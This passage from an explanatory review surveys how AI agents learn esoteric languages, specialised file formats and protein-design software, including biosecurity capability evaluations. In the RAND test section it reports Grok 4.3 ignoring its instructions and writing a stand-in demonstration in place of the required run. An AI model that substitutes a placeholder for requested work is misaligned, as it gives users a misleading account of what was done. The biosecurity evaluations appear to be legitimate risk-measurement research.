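For Brainfuck, the explanation is fairly clear. The code could already do arithmetic on decimal digits and print the results, which is most of what many of the problems require. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could combine these functions into solutions but had not managed to write the functions themselves, even when the advice described them in detail. Haiku could not do much with the functions either.

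The Befunge-98 results are harder to explain. The only helper code for that language was a simulator that runs Befunge programs, and the agents already had unlimited use of an interpreter. GPT-5.4 mini still went from solving 15 problems to solving 64. Perhaps a simulator in Python made it easier to test many inputs at once or to see where a program went wrong. The simulator had no functions for generating Befunge code, so this result does not support the general claim that the agents lacked what they needed to build generators.

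Sonnet solved 78 problems in Befunge-98, which was also more than the 64 Opus had solved without help. This matters to people who write skills for agents, because a script taken from one agent's work can help another agent outperform the first, while instructions alone may not help at all. However, the agents that received advice here were poor at carrying it out. Written advice may be more useful to an agent that could carry out an approach but hasn't thought of it.

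The researchers also capped each agent's interpreter runs at 3, 5, 15 or 30 per problem. Opus 4.6 solved more problems in both languages as the cap rose. Sonnet improved in Befunge-98 but not in Brainfuck, and Haiku did poorly in both, solving only 4 problems in each even with unlimited runs. More computation did not explain Opus's lead over Sonnet, since Opus solved all of the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half as many output tokens as Sonnet used.

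Sharma and colleagues conclude that extra resources amplify a useful strategy but do not create one. This fits the three Claude models they tested, although the limit may have been less strict than it looks, because it applied to the benchmark's interpreter and an agent with Python can write its own. Opus had written the simulator in the helper code.

### Building tools for other kinds of work

A Brainfuck generator is a tool that an agent builds for itself. *Tool-Genesis*, a 2026 benchmark, tests tool-building in more ordinary settings. It describes what users need but does not specify the tool, so the agent has to design the interface, write the code and use the result on realistic tasks. With a single attempt, even leading models of early 2026 often got the interface or the code wrong, and small mistakes led to much larger losses on the tasks that depended on the tool.

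The agents in the Brainfuck test had the advantage of a reference card that defined each command exactly, so they never had to guess what the tool was for. They could also test each function before relying on it, and correct the library whenever a later problem exposed a mistake. Opus would have failed the addition problem with only one attempt. The agents' success is therefore good evidence that strong agents can build tools when the target is precisely specified and testing is easy, but weaker evidence that they can do so when the requirements are vague.

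### A spread of 88 points

The same six agents are much closer together on standard coding benchmarks. Sharma and colleagues compared the published scores:

| Benchmark | Highest score | Lowest score | Spread in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 79.6 | 73.0 | 6.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 75.1 | 41.8 | 33.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 84.7 | 41.2 | 43.5 |
| Four esoteric languages | 99.7 | 11.3 | 88.4 |

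The wide spread would still be 75 points without Kimi K2.5, whose identity is doubtful, and the spread on SWE-bench Verified would stay at 6.6. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, most of the spread comes from Haiku 4.5, since the other five agents score within about three points of one another.

When problems are closely related, agents' scores will spread widely even if the underlying difference between the agents is small. In the Brainfuck session, one good arithmetic library helps with dozens of problems, so an agent that can build it gains dozens of points and an agent that cannot gains almost none. GPT-5.4 mini's rise from 8 to 53 shows how much this one obstacle can affect a score. By contrast, the problems in SWE-bench Verified come from many separate bug reports, and solving one seldom helps with the next.

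The order of the agents is less surprising than the gaps between them. Terminal-Bench 2.0 ranks the six in almost the same order as the esoteric languages do, with two pairs of neighbours swapped. SWE-bench Verified agrees less well. Kimi K2.5 leads GPT-5.4 mini by 3.8 points there but trails it by 21 on the esoteric languages. SWE-bench Verified scores alone gave no reason to expect such large gaps, though Terminal-Bench scores would have been enough to guess which agent would come first and which would struggle.

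### What is left of the argument about in-context learning

The abstract of *EsoLang-Bench* for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, drew a strong conclusion from the low scores, that in-context learning "primarily activates training priors rather than enabling genuine learning". Priors here means what a model already knows from training. Brown and colleagues had left this question open in 2020. The argument can be set out as follows:

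1. The models can solve the problems, because they solve them in Python.
2. They saw very little of the esoteric languages in training.
3. The prompt contains all the information needed to write the solutions.
4. So if models could really learn from their context, documentation and examples would lead to much better scores.
5. The scores stayed close to zero, and examples hardly changed them.
6. Therefore in-context learning mainly activates what models already know.

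The evidence still supports the claim that the models can solve the underlying problems, since each of the four models with a reported Python score solved at least 79 of the 80 in Python.

The claim about training data holds only in a weaker form. Sharma and Chopra counted 684,596 public repositories tagged as Python on the code-sharing site GitHub, 2,028 tagged as Brainfuck and 11 tagged as Shakespeare. The languages are rare by comparison, but 2,028 repositories are enough for a model to learn Brainfuck's eight commands. The June paper does not claim that the languages were new to the agents.

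The claim about the prompt has another problem. As evidence that the documentation was sufficient, Sharma and Chopra report that one of them wrote solutions to most of the problems using only the documentation and the interpreter. With the interpreter, that author could run a program, see what went wrong and fix it, whereas a model with only the documentation had to get every character right the first time. The author's solutions show that documentation and an interpreter are sufficient together, which is much closer to the conditions in June.

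The argument fails at the inference in the fourth step. A model may learn a language's rules and still be unable to write thousands of characters in it without a mistake, just as a person who knows long division may be unable to divide two 50-digit numbers mentally. A low score is therefore not enough to tell whether a model hasn't learned the rules or can't apply them at that length. The generator added no information about Brainfuck, so GPT-5.4's rise from 29 to 79 suggests that much of the difficulty was in applying the rules at length.

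The small effect of examples is also weak evidence, because most of the problems were so far beyond the models' reach that three short examples had little chance of helping. Examples sometimes did help where there was room for improvement. In Befunge-98, for instance, GPT-5.4 went from solving 2 problems to solving 7. Such gains barely raised the average because most of the other scores stayed at or near zero.

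The March test therefore supports only a narrower conclusion, that the models tested could not write substantial programs in these languages from documentation and examples alone. Sharma and Chopra still attribute the failures to the languages being outside the training data. Rarity probably makes a language harder to write directly, but GPT-5.4 solved 319 of 320 problems three months later.

The June results do not prove the opposite conclusion either. The agents clearly learned something in context, since they got better at these problems by reading test results and their own files while their weights stayed fixed. But they may have known Brainfuck's rules from training and learned a way of working rather than the language. An experiment could settle this by randomly assigning new symbols to the eight commands and supplying a matching reference card. An agent relying on memory of Brainfuck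 would then make mistakes that an agent reading the card would not. The tests with Huawei's Cangjie are better evidence of learning a language from its manual, because two of the models could write almost none of it without help.

The strategy that worked in June also depended heavily on what the agents already knew. They could solve the Brainfuck problems because they were good at Python, JavaScript or Rust. In that sense training did supply most of the ability, as the original argument held. But it was a mistake to treat this as an alternative to learning, because the agents used an old skill to get control of a language they could barely write by hand.

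### Does writing Python count as learning Brainfuck?

An agent that writes a Brainfuck generator has to know what the language's commands do, because a mistake about any of them will make the output fail. Someone who writes a compiler, a program that translates one language into another, needs the same knowledge of the output language. Few people would deny that this person understands the machine's instructions just because a program writes them out. GPT-5.4 could also use Brainfuck correctly by the definition used for tools, since its programs ran and gave the right answers.

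But the generator makes some kinds of knowledge unnecessary. Its author needs to understand short patterns, such as the loop that adds one cell to another, and can then forget the symbols and think in Python. The test didn't require an agent to read, debug or shorten a long Brainfuck program that someone else had written. An agent might score 79 out of 80 and still do badly at all three tasks. A person who had learned to write Brainfuck by hand would probably do better at them.

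The right score depends on what an evaluator wants to know. The 79 out of 80 is the right measure of whether an agent can deliver working Brainfuck programs, because real agents usually have Python. The 29 is a closer measure of how fluently it writes the language itself, with the reservation about the missing command line. The 2 out of 80 measures how many correct programs a model can write in one attempt without running any of them, a question that rarely comes up in practice.

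Generators also have limits with unfamiliar tools. They work when the agent has precise rules for the target and can check the output quickly, as with some company-specific languages and configuration files. They help much less when the agent can produce valid input but doesn't understand the results, as in the example of the sagging beam.

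## Specialised data formats

Like Brainfuck, many file formats used in professional work have exact rules and output that is quick to test. Examples include formats for chemical structures, protein models and business processes. Their designers publish a specification, and usually a program called a checker can test whether a file is valid and report the errors. But a checker tests only the rules written into it, so a file can pass and still be wrong.

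### Syntax, references and meaning

Business Process Model and Notation (BPMN) is a standard way to draw how an organisation works, as a diagram of tasks, decisions and arrows. Programs exchange these diagrams as XML, a text format that marks each item with named tags. Deja (2026), in *tok*, presents a shorter notation that a program converts to this XML, and uses a library loan as an example. A reader requests a book, a librarian searches the catalogue, and the librarian then either points to a local copy or orders the book from elsewhere. These lines cover one branch of that decision in tok:

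```
lane librarian "Librarian"
  xor available "Is the book held locally?"
  user order "Order from another library"
flow available -> order "no"
```

In BPMN's XML, the same branch looks roughly like this:

```xml
<lane id="librarian" name="Librarian">
  <flowNodeRef>available</flowNodeRef>
  <flowNodeRef>order</flowNodeRef>
</lane>
<exclusiveGateway id="available" name="Is the book held locally?"/>
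<userTask id="order" name="Order from another library"/>
<sequenceFlow id="flow_5" name="no"
              sourceRef="available" targetRef="order"/>
```

The whole process takes 134 tokens in tok and 699 in XML. Adding the position of every box and arrow brings the XML to 2,173 tokens.

A model has to get the syntax right, because a missing quotation mark or bracket can make the file unreadable. It also has to keep the parts of the file consistent. If `targetRef` were `ordr`, the syntax would be fine, but the arrow would lead to a task that doesn't exist. *BPMN Assistant* (2025), which had models write process files, counts such references as failures along with broken syntax. The file also has to describe the right process. If the model swapped the labels "yes" and "no", the file would still satisfy every rule, but the library would order the books it already had.

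### Token costs and files that need a program

A longer format uses more tokens and gives a model more places to make a mistake. Deja measured 893 BPMN files from 37 programs. On average, the files as exported took 7.7 times as many tokens as their tok versions. With the diagram, the programs' own additions and unnecessary spacing removed, the XML took only 2.2 times as many. Most of the saving therefore came from leaving out material that a model doesn't need to write, which is possible without a new notation.

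Some compact formats lose information. *JTON* (2026) found that CSV, which separates table cells with commas, used the fewest tokens of six formats, but missing values and empty text look the same in CSV. *FinSheet-Bench* (2026) converted financial spreadsheets to CSV and warns that its scores therefore do not measure how well models understand the original Excel files.

A model needs a program even to open a binary file. A modern Excel file, for example, is a compressed archive. A model given its raw bytes would have to decompress them token by token, while an ordinary library can open the file immediately and change a single cell. Scanned PDFs contain pictures of pages, and in *StagedWorkspace* (2026), text searches over old scans often found nothing unless a parser had first made a text copy.

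A text file can also be too large for a model to read. *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (Pator, 2026) reports that one patient's complete medical record can exceed 800,000 lines in FHIR, the standard format for exchanging health data. Even at five tokens a line, that is 4 million tokens. An agent has to use a program to extract the relevant part, so it needs to know how to query the format. In *FHIRPath-QA* (Frew, Bheda and Tripp, 2026), models wrote such queries to answer questions, and none answered more than 42% correctly without further training.

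### Four models learn tok

Deja tested four models on turning 87 written descriptions, taken from two public datasets, into process files. In one setup, the model received a one-page reference with a worked example. Software checked its file and returned any errors, and the model had up to four attempts. In another setup, the model worked as an agent with the same reference, a skill of about 180 words and a checker that it could call itself. The models also did the same tasks in BPMN XML, with an equivalent reference and checker.

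To judge the final files, Deja converted the tok files to XML and tested all of them against the official BPMN schema and the rules of bpmnlint, a checker from another developer. These are the shares of valid files, with the two datasets combined:

| Model | tok, one page | tok, agent | XML, one page | XML, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 96.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
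| Beam | 94.8% | 98.9% | 100% | 24.1% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 88.5% | 97.7% | 100% | 98.9% |

On the separate datasets, the tok results ranged from 85.7% to 100% with the one-page reference and from 97.6% to 100% for agents. The models had not seen tok before, but they knew BPMN, and tok's keywords stand for BPMN elements, so they were learning a new notation for familiar concepts. Both setups also included a checker, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model can learn from the page alone.

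Nearly all of Beam's calls to the XML checker arrived without the document, so its 24.1% has little to do with XML. Deja traced the problem to the name of the tool's parameter, `xml`. After he renamed it `text`, the document arrived in all three trials.

The shorter notation, tok, saved tokens only for models that wrote it correctly within a few attempts. On one dataset, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote 1,142 tokens per task in tok and 3,579 in XML, but its total token use, including what it read, was only 25% lower in tok than in XML. On the same dataset, gpt-oss 120B used 11,670 tokens per task in tok and 6,550 in XML, because it needed more attempts in tok.

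Deja designed tok and wrote the reference pages and the skill, which is a reason for caution. However, the process descriptions and the final validity test came from other people, and XML did at least as well as tok on validity with the one-page references.

### What the validity scores leave out

Deja also compared the order of activities in each file with a reference answer, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and extra connections. With the one-page references, the models averaged between 0.35 and 0.54, with no significant difference between the notations. The models produced valid XML for every description, but the processes they described agreed only moderately with the reference answers. Some of the disagreement is harmless, since people can reasonably draw the same process in different ways.

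Checkers also differ in what they catch. Deja planted 1,411 faults in correct models, such as duplicate identifiers and arrows to missing tasks. The official schema alone caught 22.7% of them. Counting both errors and warnings, the schema and bpmnlint's correctness rules together flagged 85.8%, and tok's checker flagged 98.2%. Counting only errors, the two XML checkers together caught 82.6% and tok's checker caught 56.5%, so a harness that ignored warnings would catch more faults with the XML checkers.

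All of these faults were in the model's structure, unlike the swapped labels in the library example. Even among structural faults, tok's checker missed four of five deadlocks, in which a process takes one of several paths and then waits for all of them to finish.

A valid file may also fail in another program. PM4Py, a library for analysing processes, found no arrows in any of 47 BPMN files that tok exported. It looks for arrows in elements that the standard makes optional, and tok leaves those out.

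### Other comparisons of process notations

Older open models had much more trouble with BPMN XML. Lauer, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Business Process Modeling Competences of Large Language Models*, tested 17 models from 2024 and early 2025 on 105 descriptions, allowing one attempt to repair each invalid file. They dropped six models that averaged fewer than 30 valid files. Among the other eleven, the share of valid files ranged from 31% to 97%, and only Llama 3.3 70B exceeded 90%. Deja's models were mostly newer and had up to three chances to repair a file, so either difference could explain their perfect scores.

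Falcon3 10B had the lowest validity of the eleven models but the highest score for following BPMN's modelling rules. Lauer and colleagues could score only valid files, so this score left out more than two thirds of Falcon3's attempts. They also gave a separate set of nine descriptions to five professional modellers and the language models. The professionals scored 0.52 for agreement with the reference answers, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.50. A middling score is therefore weak evidence that a model has misunderstood a process.

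*What is the Best Process Model Representation?* (Brissard, Cuppens and Zouaq, 2025) compared nine notations for process models using one language model, Llama 3.3 70B. Mermaid, a common language for diagrams, took 93% fewer tokens than full BPMN XML, and its files were slightly closer to the reference answers (0.48 compared with 0.43, on a scale from 0 to 1). But compactness alone did not make a notation easier to write. POWL code, which describes a process as a Python program, was just as compact as Mermaid but scored 0.27, partly because 40% of the files were invalid.

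A notation that nests each branch inside the decision it belongs to scored highest, at 0.54. Nesting removes most cross-references, which may be why the notation did well. But it could not represent about two thirds of the processes in the dataset, so its score may come from simpler cases.

### The same molecule in different formats

Chemistry allows a cleaner comparison, because software can check whether two files describe the same molecule. In *Molecular Representations for Large Language Models*, Runcie, Imrie and Deane (2026) gave models the same tasks in several formats, without tools. Acetic acid, for example, is "ethanoic acid" as a systematic name and `CC(=O)O` in SMILES, a widely used notation that traces a path through the atoms. The researchers also designed their own format, MolJSON, which lists every atom with an identifier and every bond as a pair of identifiers.

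| GPT-5's task | MolJSON | SMILES | Systematic name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the bonds between two atoms | 98.5% | 92.2% | 82.7% |
| Design a molecule to a specification | 95.3% | 64.0% | 76.3% |

GPT-5 did best with MolJSON, a format it had never seen, even though MolJSON is much longer than SMILES. Having an explicit list apparently helped more than familiarity or brevity. When counting bonds, GPT-5 also wrote fewer tokens with MolJSON (an average of 1,021, versus 1,854 with SMILES), probably because it did not have to work out the structure first.

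The format mattered most when the model had to write it. GPT-5 translated systematic names into SMILES correctly 43.7% of the time. Accuracy rose to 48.3% when the input was MolJSON instead of names, and to 71.0% when the input was still names but the output was MolJSON. Some of that gain may come from the test software, which supplied MolJSON's schema and required the output to fit it, but provided no such help with SMILES syntax.

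Other tasks gave different results. In *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs*, Raja, Morris and Chai (2026) tested 16 models on eight tasks in nine formats and found that no format was consistently best. When GPT-5.4-Mini wrote molecules from verbal descriptions, their average similarity to the correct structure, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.61 in SMILES and 0.30 in MolJSON. In SMILES, 91.6% of its answers were valid molecules, but many were evidently the wrong ones.

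Valid output is the weakest evidence of a model's skill when the format makes invalid output almost impossible. In the SELFIES notation, any sequence of permitted symbols represents a valid molecule. In tests by Runcie and colleagues, GPT-5-mini wrote 394 valid SELFIES strings, but only 13 described the right molecule.

### Medical records in four layouts

Pator gave five open models the prescription histories of 200 simulated patients and asked which drugs each patient was currently taking. The histories appeared as raw JSON, a table, a timeline or plain sentences. Mistral-7B scored 0.72 with JSON and 0.91 with sentences, where 1 is perfect. The sentences listed the current drugs under their own heading, so the conversion program had already done much of the task. But the model also scored 0.88 with the table, which had no such grouping. This suggests that most of the gain came from the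 simpler layout.

Llama 3.3 70B seemed to show the reverse, scoring 0.996 with JSON and 0.985 with sentences. With sentences, however, it answered perfectly for 197 patients, and the software could not parse its other three replies. JSON's lead therefore came from formatting errors in those replies, which are weak evidence of how well the model had read the records.

The format of text that models only have to read may matter little for stronger models. *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems* (2026) tested agents with the same information in four text formats, and average accuracy for each format was between 72% and 75%. The scores of the three strongest commercial models varied by at most 5.4 points between formats, while those of open models varied by about 10 to 20 points.

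### What a test should record

Results on a specialised format are hard to interpret unless evaluators state the exact format and version, and whether the model had to write optional parts such as diagram positions. The programs that convert files also affect scores. When GPT-5-mini converted MolJSON to MOL, an older chemical file format, it often put one header line in the wrong place. A more tolerant parser raised its accuracy on the same answers from 22.1% to 41.2%. Evaluators should also name the checker, state whether warnings counted, and report how many times the model could use the checker.

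Validity and correctness need separate figures, and both should cover every attempt:

share of attempts that are correct = share that are valid × share of valid files that are correct

Deng and Morris (2026), in *MolReps*, trained a small Qwen model to convert between molecular formats. On molecules that were not in the training data, valid answers rose from 20.4% to 58.1% of all attempts. The share of valid answers that were exact matches fell from 3.9% to 3.1%. Because many more answers were valid, exact matches still rose from about 0.8% to 1.8% of all attempts, which left about 98% of the conversions wrong.

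## Scientific and professional software

Making a valid call is only a small part of using specialist software. An engineer checking whether a beam will sag too far has to choose a suitable program, decide how finely to divide the beam in the simulation, notice when a result looks implausible, and judge when further runs are no longer worth the time. A tool's schema covers almost none of this, and the program will often run without reporting an error even when the user has made poor choices.

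Researchers have tested these skills most directly in computational biology, especially protein design. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. A typical workflow uses three programs. RFdiffusion generates a backbone, the outline of a new shape. ProteinMPNN proposes chains of amino acids that might fold into it. A structure predictor such as AlphaFold3 or Boltz-2 then estimates the shape each chain would take and gives confidence scores. The first two programs involve chance, so a second run gives different candidates, and many candidates are useless. Designing a protein therefore takes more than running each program once without an error. A designer has to generate many candidates, score them in several ways, discard most and revise the rest.

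### Suitable tools, shallow checking

Kim and Romero (2026), in *Benchmarking and behavioral characterization of LLM agents for protein design*, tested whole workflows of this kind. Their benchmark, BioDesignBench, has 76 tasks, such as designing an antibody or modifying an enzyme, drawn from research published between 2024 and 2026. Agents could call 17 tools through an MCP server. They were scored out of 100, with up to 35 points for the quality of the final designs, as estimated by Boltz-2, and up to 35 for their method, meaning which tools they chose and how well they ordered and checked the steps. The remaining 30 points covered feasibility, novelty and diversity.

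Each model worked under two conditions. In the unguided one it called single tools, and in the guided one it called ready-made workflows that combine several tools. These are the average scores on the leaderboard of Romero Lab's *BioDesignBench*:

| Model | Unguided | Guided |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 60.4 | 58.5 |
| GPT-5 | 55.6 | 55.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.2 | 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.1 | 8.8 |

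A fixed pipeline, which runs the same steps for every task, scored 54.2. DeepSeek V3 and GPT-5 scored higher. No model reached the human expert's 61.2, although DeepSeek V3 came within a point. A second human baseline, which the leaderboard calls an oracle, scored 74.8.

Kim and Romero found that agents generally picked suitable tools but then evaluated candidates too shallowly, rarely compared alternatives and stopped too early. The agents generated backbones about as often as the expert did but ran scoring tools only about 14% as much.

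Guidance brought the agents' range of tools closer to the expert's but did not make their evaluation more thorough. This is probably because a ready-made workflow fixes which programs run and in what order, so an agent no longer forgets a step. The agent must still decide how many candidates to run through the workflow, how many kinds of score to compare, and whether to go back and revise. It may even take finishing the workflow as a sign that it can stop.

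The researchers then reran 18 of the tasks and required at least three kinds of measurement for every candidate. DeepSeek V3's score rose from 58.7 to 68.1 and GPT-5's from 46.8 to 62.7. Kim and Romero conclude that the models are limited by their behaviour, not their basic capability.

The breakdown of the scores supports only part of that. DeepSeek V3 scored 16.1 for design quality both before and after, and GPT-5's design quality score fell from 15.4 to 15.0. Most of the improvement came from points for method, which agents earn by using more kinds of tool and checking intermediate results. The agents could evaluate more when told to, but there is no sign that this led to better proteins. In a control run with a similar amount of computation but only a narrow range of measurements, GPT-5 still reached 61.5, so variety may have mattered little for that model. DeepSeek V3's score fell slightly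 in the same control.

The expert's lead also comes from choice of tools. On these 18 tasks the expert scored 56.7, two points below DeepSeek V3 without any intervention, and received only 11.1 points for quality. So the finding that agents fall short of experts is mainly about how they work. Laboratory tests would be needed to show whether the expert's more careful method yields proteins that function better, since Boltz-2's confidence is only a prediction.

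### Three tests with a biosecurity purpose

Software that helps design medicines can also help someone who wants to cause harm, so biosecurity researchers want to know how much agents lower the skill needed to use it. In *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026) divided the redesign of a viral protein into one planning task and eight steps, and withheld the hazardous details from publication. Seven of the 15 models refused every task, so the evaluation could not measure their ability. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro performed best among the others.

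In all ten attempts, both models chose suitable design and validation programs and correctly prepared the file describing the protein's structure. They averaged only 0.20 and 0.30 out of 1 on forming a design strategy, which requires combining biological knowledge with published evidence. As in BioDesignBench, the models were much better at choosing a tool than at working out what to do with it.

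Gemini 3 Pro was the only model to get a perfect score at least once on each of the eight steps. That is a weak form of success, because a user needs all the steps to work in the same run. Cai and colleagues suggest estimating the success rate of the whole workflow by multiplying the rates for each step. Gemini 3 Pro got a perfect score every time on four steps, 30% of the time on two, and 50% and 60% of the time on the other two. Its estimated rate is therefore 0.3² × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.027, or about one run in 37. This assumes that the steps are independent and that each must be perfect. However, the prompts supplied correct answers from earlier steps where the agent needed them, so mistakes could not build up as they would in real work.

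Some weaker models could operate the software but often stopped before using it. On the step that required running ProteinMPNN, DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 0.29, but its average was 0.97 when Cai and colleagues excluded the runs in which it had stopped early. The same exclusion raised Kimi K2's average from 0.48 to 0.96. The higher averages may be based on few runs, but the differences are large enough to take seriously.

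Eleven experts attempted three of the tasks. They averaged 0.86 on running ProteinMPNN, the same as Claude Sonnet 4. They did worse than the two best models at choosing the most promising designs from AlphaFold3's output (0.70, compared with 0.90 and 0.92) and at writing a plan, for which they had one hour. Even people with doctorates in the field can evidently be unfamiliar with a tool. Experts with hands-on experience of such programs scored 0.94 with ProteinMPNN, and the others scored 0.72.

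*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that every agent beat the median expert on all three of its tasks. The tasks were designing DNA fragments that join into a longer sequence, writing a script for a laboratory robot, and a dual-use task concerning the screening of DNA orders. On fragment design, the experts averaged 0.33 and the eight models scored between 0.70 and 1.00. On the robot script, the experts averaged 0.20 and the models scored between 0.51 and 1.00. The experts averaged 0.22 on the screening task, but three models refused every attempt and a fourth refused more than 90%, so the finding for that task does not cover all eight models.

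The experts' low scores reflect the test conditions more than their knowledge of biology. They had to solve each task by writing Python, without AI assistance and within five hours. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a biologist would normally design fragments with a dedicated program or by hand, and they found programming errors in several of the experts' answers. ABC-Bench therefore shows that agents write this kind of code better than most biologists who can program a little. The results might be quite different if the biologists used their usual tools.

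A laboratory test made the robot result more convincing. OpenAI's o4-mini-high received the instructions for a standard DNA assembly kit and webcam photographs of the robot, and wrote the script. A human assistant ran it and returned any error messages word for word. The usual mistakes were wrong labware identifiers and wrong gripper commands, which the model corrected after seeing the error once. All three experiments produced the right DNA. The success rate was higher than in the simulated task, where the model could check its script in the vendor's simulator but did not always do so. In the laboratory, the assistant kept running the script until the errors were gone.

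RAND, an American research institute, tested newer models in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first asked seven agents which program suits a given job. Six of the seven scored above 80% on multiple-choice questions, with 53 options, about what programs do. Scores were mostly between 30% and 70% on questions that described a project and left the agent to work out what kind of program it needed. Part of that drop reflects refusals, and the second set of questions was different and perhaps harder.

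The agents then had to operate two programs from their source code, one that scores mutations in viral proteins and one, ESM3, that generates new proteins. Most agents that agreed to try could do the work, but not fully reliably, and they often failed because of a single mistake. In one task, they had to redesign green fluorescent protein, a harmless protein that biologists use as a glowing marker. Claude Opus 4.7 overlooked amino acids that were missing from the structure file and submitted chains of the wrong length. GPT-5.5 submitted chains without the required first amino acid, although its own output showed that it was missing. Grok 4.3 often decided that the computer was too weak to run ESM3, although it had been told otherwise, and wrote a stand-in demonstration instead.

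Adding biological detail to the prompt raised scores on the fluorescent protein, where the most detailed prompts stated the correct length. On a more complicated influenza protein, agents did worse as the prompts grew more detailed, because they more often relied on an incomplete data file. Lee and colleagues suspect that the added detail drew the agents' attention to that file. The two strongest models refused this version of the task or ran into content filters, so the trend comes from the other five.

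### Why the conclusions differ

| Test | Work required | Tools and harness | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Romero | Complete design tasks with repeated sampling | 17 prepared tools; the laboratory's own agent loop | Human expert |
| Cai and colleagues | A plan and eight separate steps | Web search, a biology library and ProteinMPNN, depending on the step; Inspect | 11 experts on three tasks |
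| Liu and colleagues | Three tasks solved mostly by writing code | Command line, Python and, for the robot, a simulator; Inspect | Experts who had to write Python |
| Lee and colleagues | Choosing programs and demonstrating two of them | Command line, Python and the programs' code; Inspect, with Cursor's agent in some runs | None |

Three of the four tests used Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, so the framework is unlikely to explain the differences among those three.

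The tasks themselves explain much more. The robot task in ABC-Bench has a published protocol and a documented programming interface, and a script either meets the criteria or fails them, so an agent gains nothing by working further on a script that passes. BioDesignBench rewards an agent for continuing to work after it has a usable result. RAND told its agents that the protein task was only a demonstration, to keep them from spending money on a full search. This excluded the filtering and comparison that BioDesignBench found lacking. An agent could do well on RAND's test and still be a poor protein designer, as Lee and colleagues themselves stress.

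The human baselines also differ. ABC-Bench took experts away from their usual tools, while ABLE gave them a program that many already knew, and the experts did far better in ABLE. The models differ as well, since RAND's all date from 2026 and the four in BioDesignBench are older. These tests cannot be placed on a common scale, and a statement such as "agents outperform biologists" is meaningful only if it specifies the task and the tools the biologists were allowed.

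### Preparing the software for an agent

Much scientific software is awkward to use, even for specialists. Users control Rosetta, a long-established protein design suite, with detailed XML scripts. Rosetta uses physics-based calculations and can handle building blocks beyond the 20 standard amino acids, unlike most machine-learning design programs. In *Protein Design with Agent Rosetta*, Teneggi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) built an environment in which an agent improves a design over many rounds. In each round, the agent sees a summary of its earlier actions, chooses the next action and receives the documentation for that action alone, which keeps unneeded documentation out of the context.

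*Reliable and Efficient Agentic Protein Design with Toolset Harnessing* (Butcher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a single interface that connects more than 50 protein design tools. On nine design tasks, agents using the interface used 86% fewer tokens and spent 64% less on graphics processors than agents without it, and more of their designs passed the computational checks. Without the interface, most of the agents' effort evidently went into getting programs to work together.

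### A campaign with laboratory results

The largest test so far had agents design binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target protein, which is how many drugs work. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), the company describes how Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview designed 30 binders per target without human help on any scientific decision. Two outside laboratories made and tested the designs. Measurements for one of the 16 targets were unusable. For the other 15, Claude produced working binders against 14, and 354 of 1,320 designs bound. The main campaigns gave these results:

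| Campaign | Designs that bound | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, all targets in one 48-hour session | 88 of 390 | 22.6% |
| Mythos Preview, all targets in one 48-hour session | 104 of 390 | 26.7% |
| Mythos Preview, a 24-hour session for each target | 158 of 450 | 35.1% |

Anthropic puts the typical rate at 10% to 15%. The separate sessions could also spend 2.8 times as much on computing per target, so their higher rate may be due as much to the larger budget as to focusing on one target.

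These agents did not stop early, because they all worked from a protocol that told them how to manage the campaign. According to the technical report, *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), the protocol was about 16,000 words long, and only a third of it was scientific guidance. The rest covered how to pace the budget, delegate work, verify results and decide when to report. The protocol required at least 50 backbones from each of seven programs for every target, and it prescribed the score for ranking designs. Anthropic revised it over trial campaigns until Claude reliably used the whole budget. The guidance in BioDesignBench had bundled tools together, whereas this protocol also specified how much generating and checking to do.

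That makes the campaign good evidence that an agent can search thoroughly when someone has described what a thorough search involves. It is much weaker evidence that the agent would have searched as thoroughly without the protocol, because Anthropic reports no run without one. Claude still chose which part of each target to bind and combined the programs in 24 different ways. It also installed every program from its public source, which ABLE and RAND had done for their agents.

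The results also allow a rare check on how well an agent judges specialist output. Of the designs Claude ranked first for a target, 49% bound, compared with 28% of all designs in the three campaigns. Most of this advantage came from the prescribed score, which Claude followed closely without measurably improving on it. On a measure of ranking accuracy where a random order would get 0.35, Claude's order got 0.48 and the structure predictors' score, recalculated afterwards, got 0.52.

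The score was also of little use for predicting failure. None of the 90 designs against maltose-binding protein, a bacterial protein with a smooth surface, was a confirmed binder, yet the median score for that target was only slightly lower than for two targets where Claude succeeded. An agent that relies on a specialist program's confidence will miss the errors that the program fails to detect, however carefully the agent runs it.

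Six of the targets had been used in open design contests held by Adaptyv, one of the two laboratories. Claude had a higher hit rate than the contestants on four of them. Against a protein called RBX1, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of 245 contest entries, and its best design bound more than ten times as tightly as the winning entry when Adaptyv measured both on the same plate. This is not a controlled comparison, because the contestants worked under different rules and budgets, and Claude's reading material included the published results of four of the contests. But Adaptyv did not know which model had made which design, and it concluded that Claude runs protein design tools at expert level or better. Adaptyv also notes that binding is only the first step towards a drug, which must work in living cells, remain stable and be safe.

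This result is more favourable than BioDesignBench's. The models were newer, the budgets were large and the protocol dealt with the main weakness Kim and Romero had found, but it is hard to say which of these mattered most.

### Programs operated through a screen

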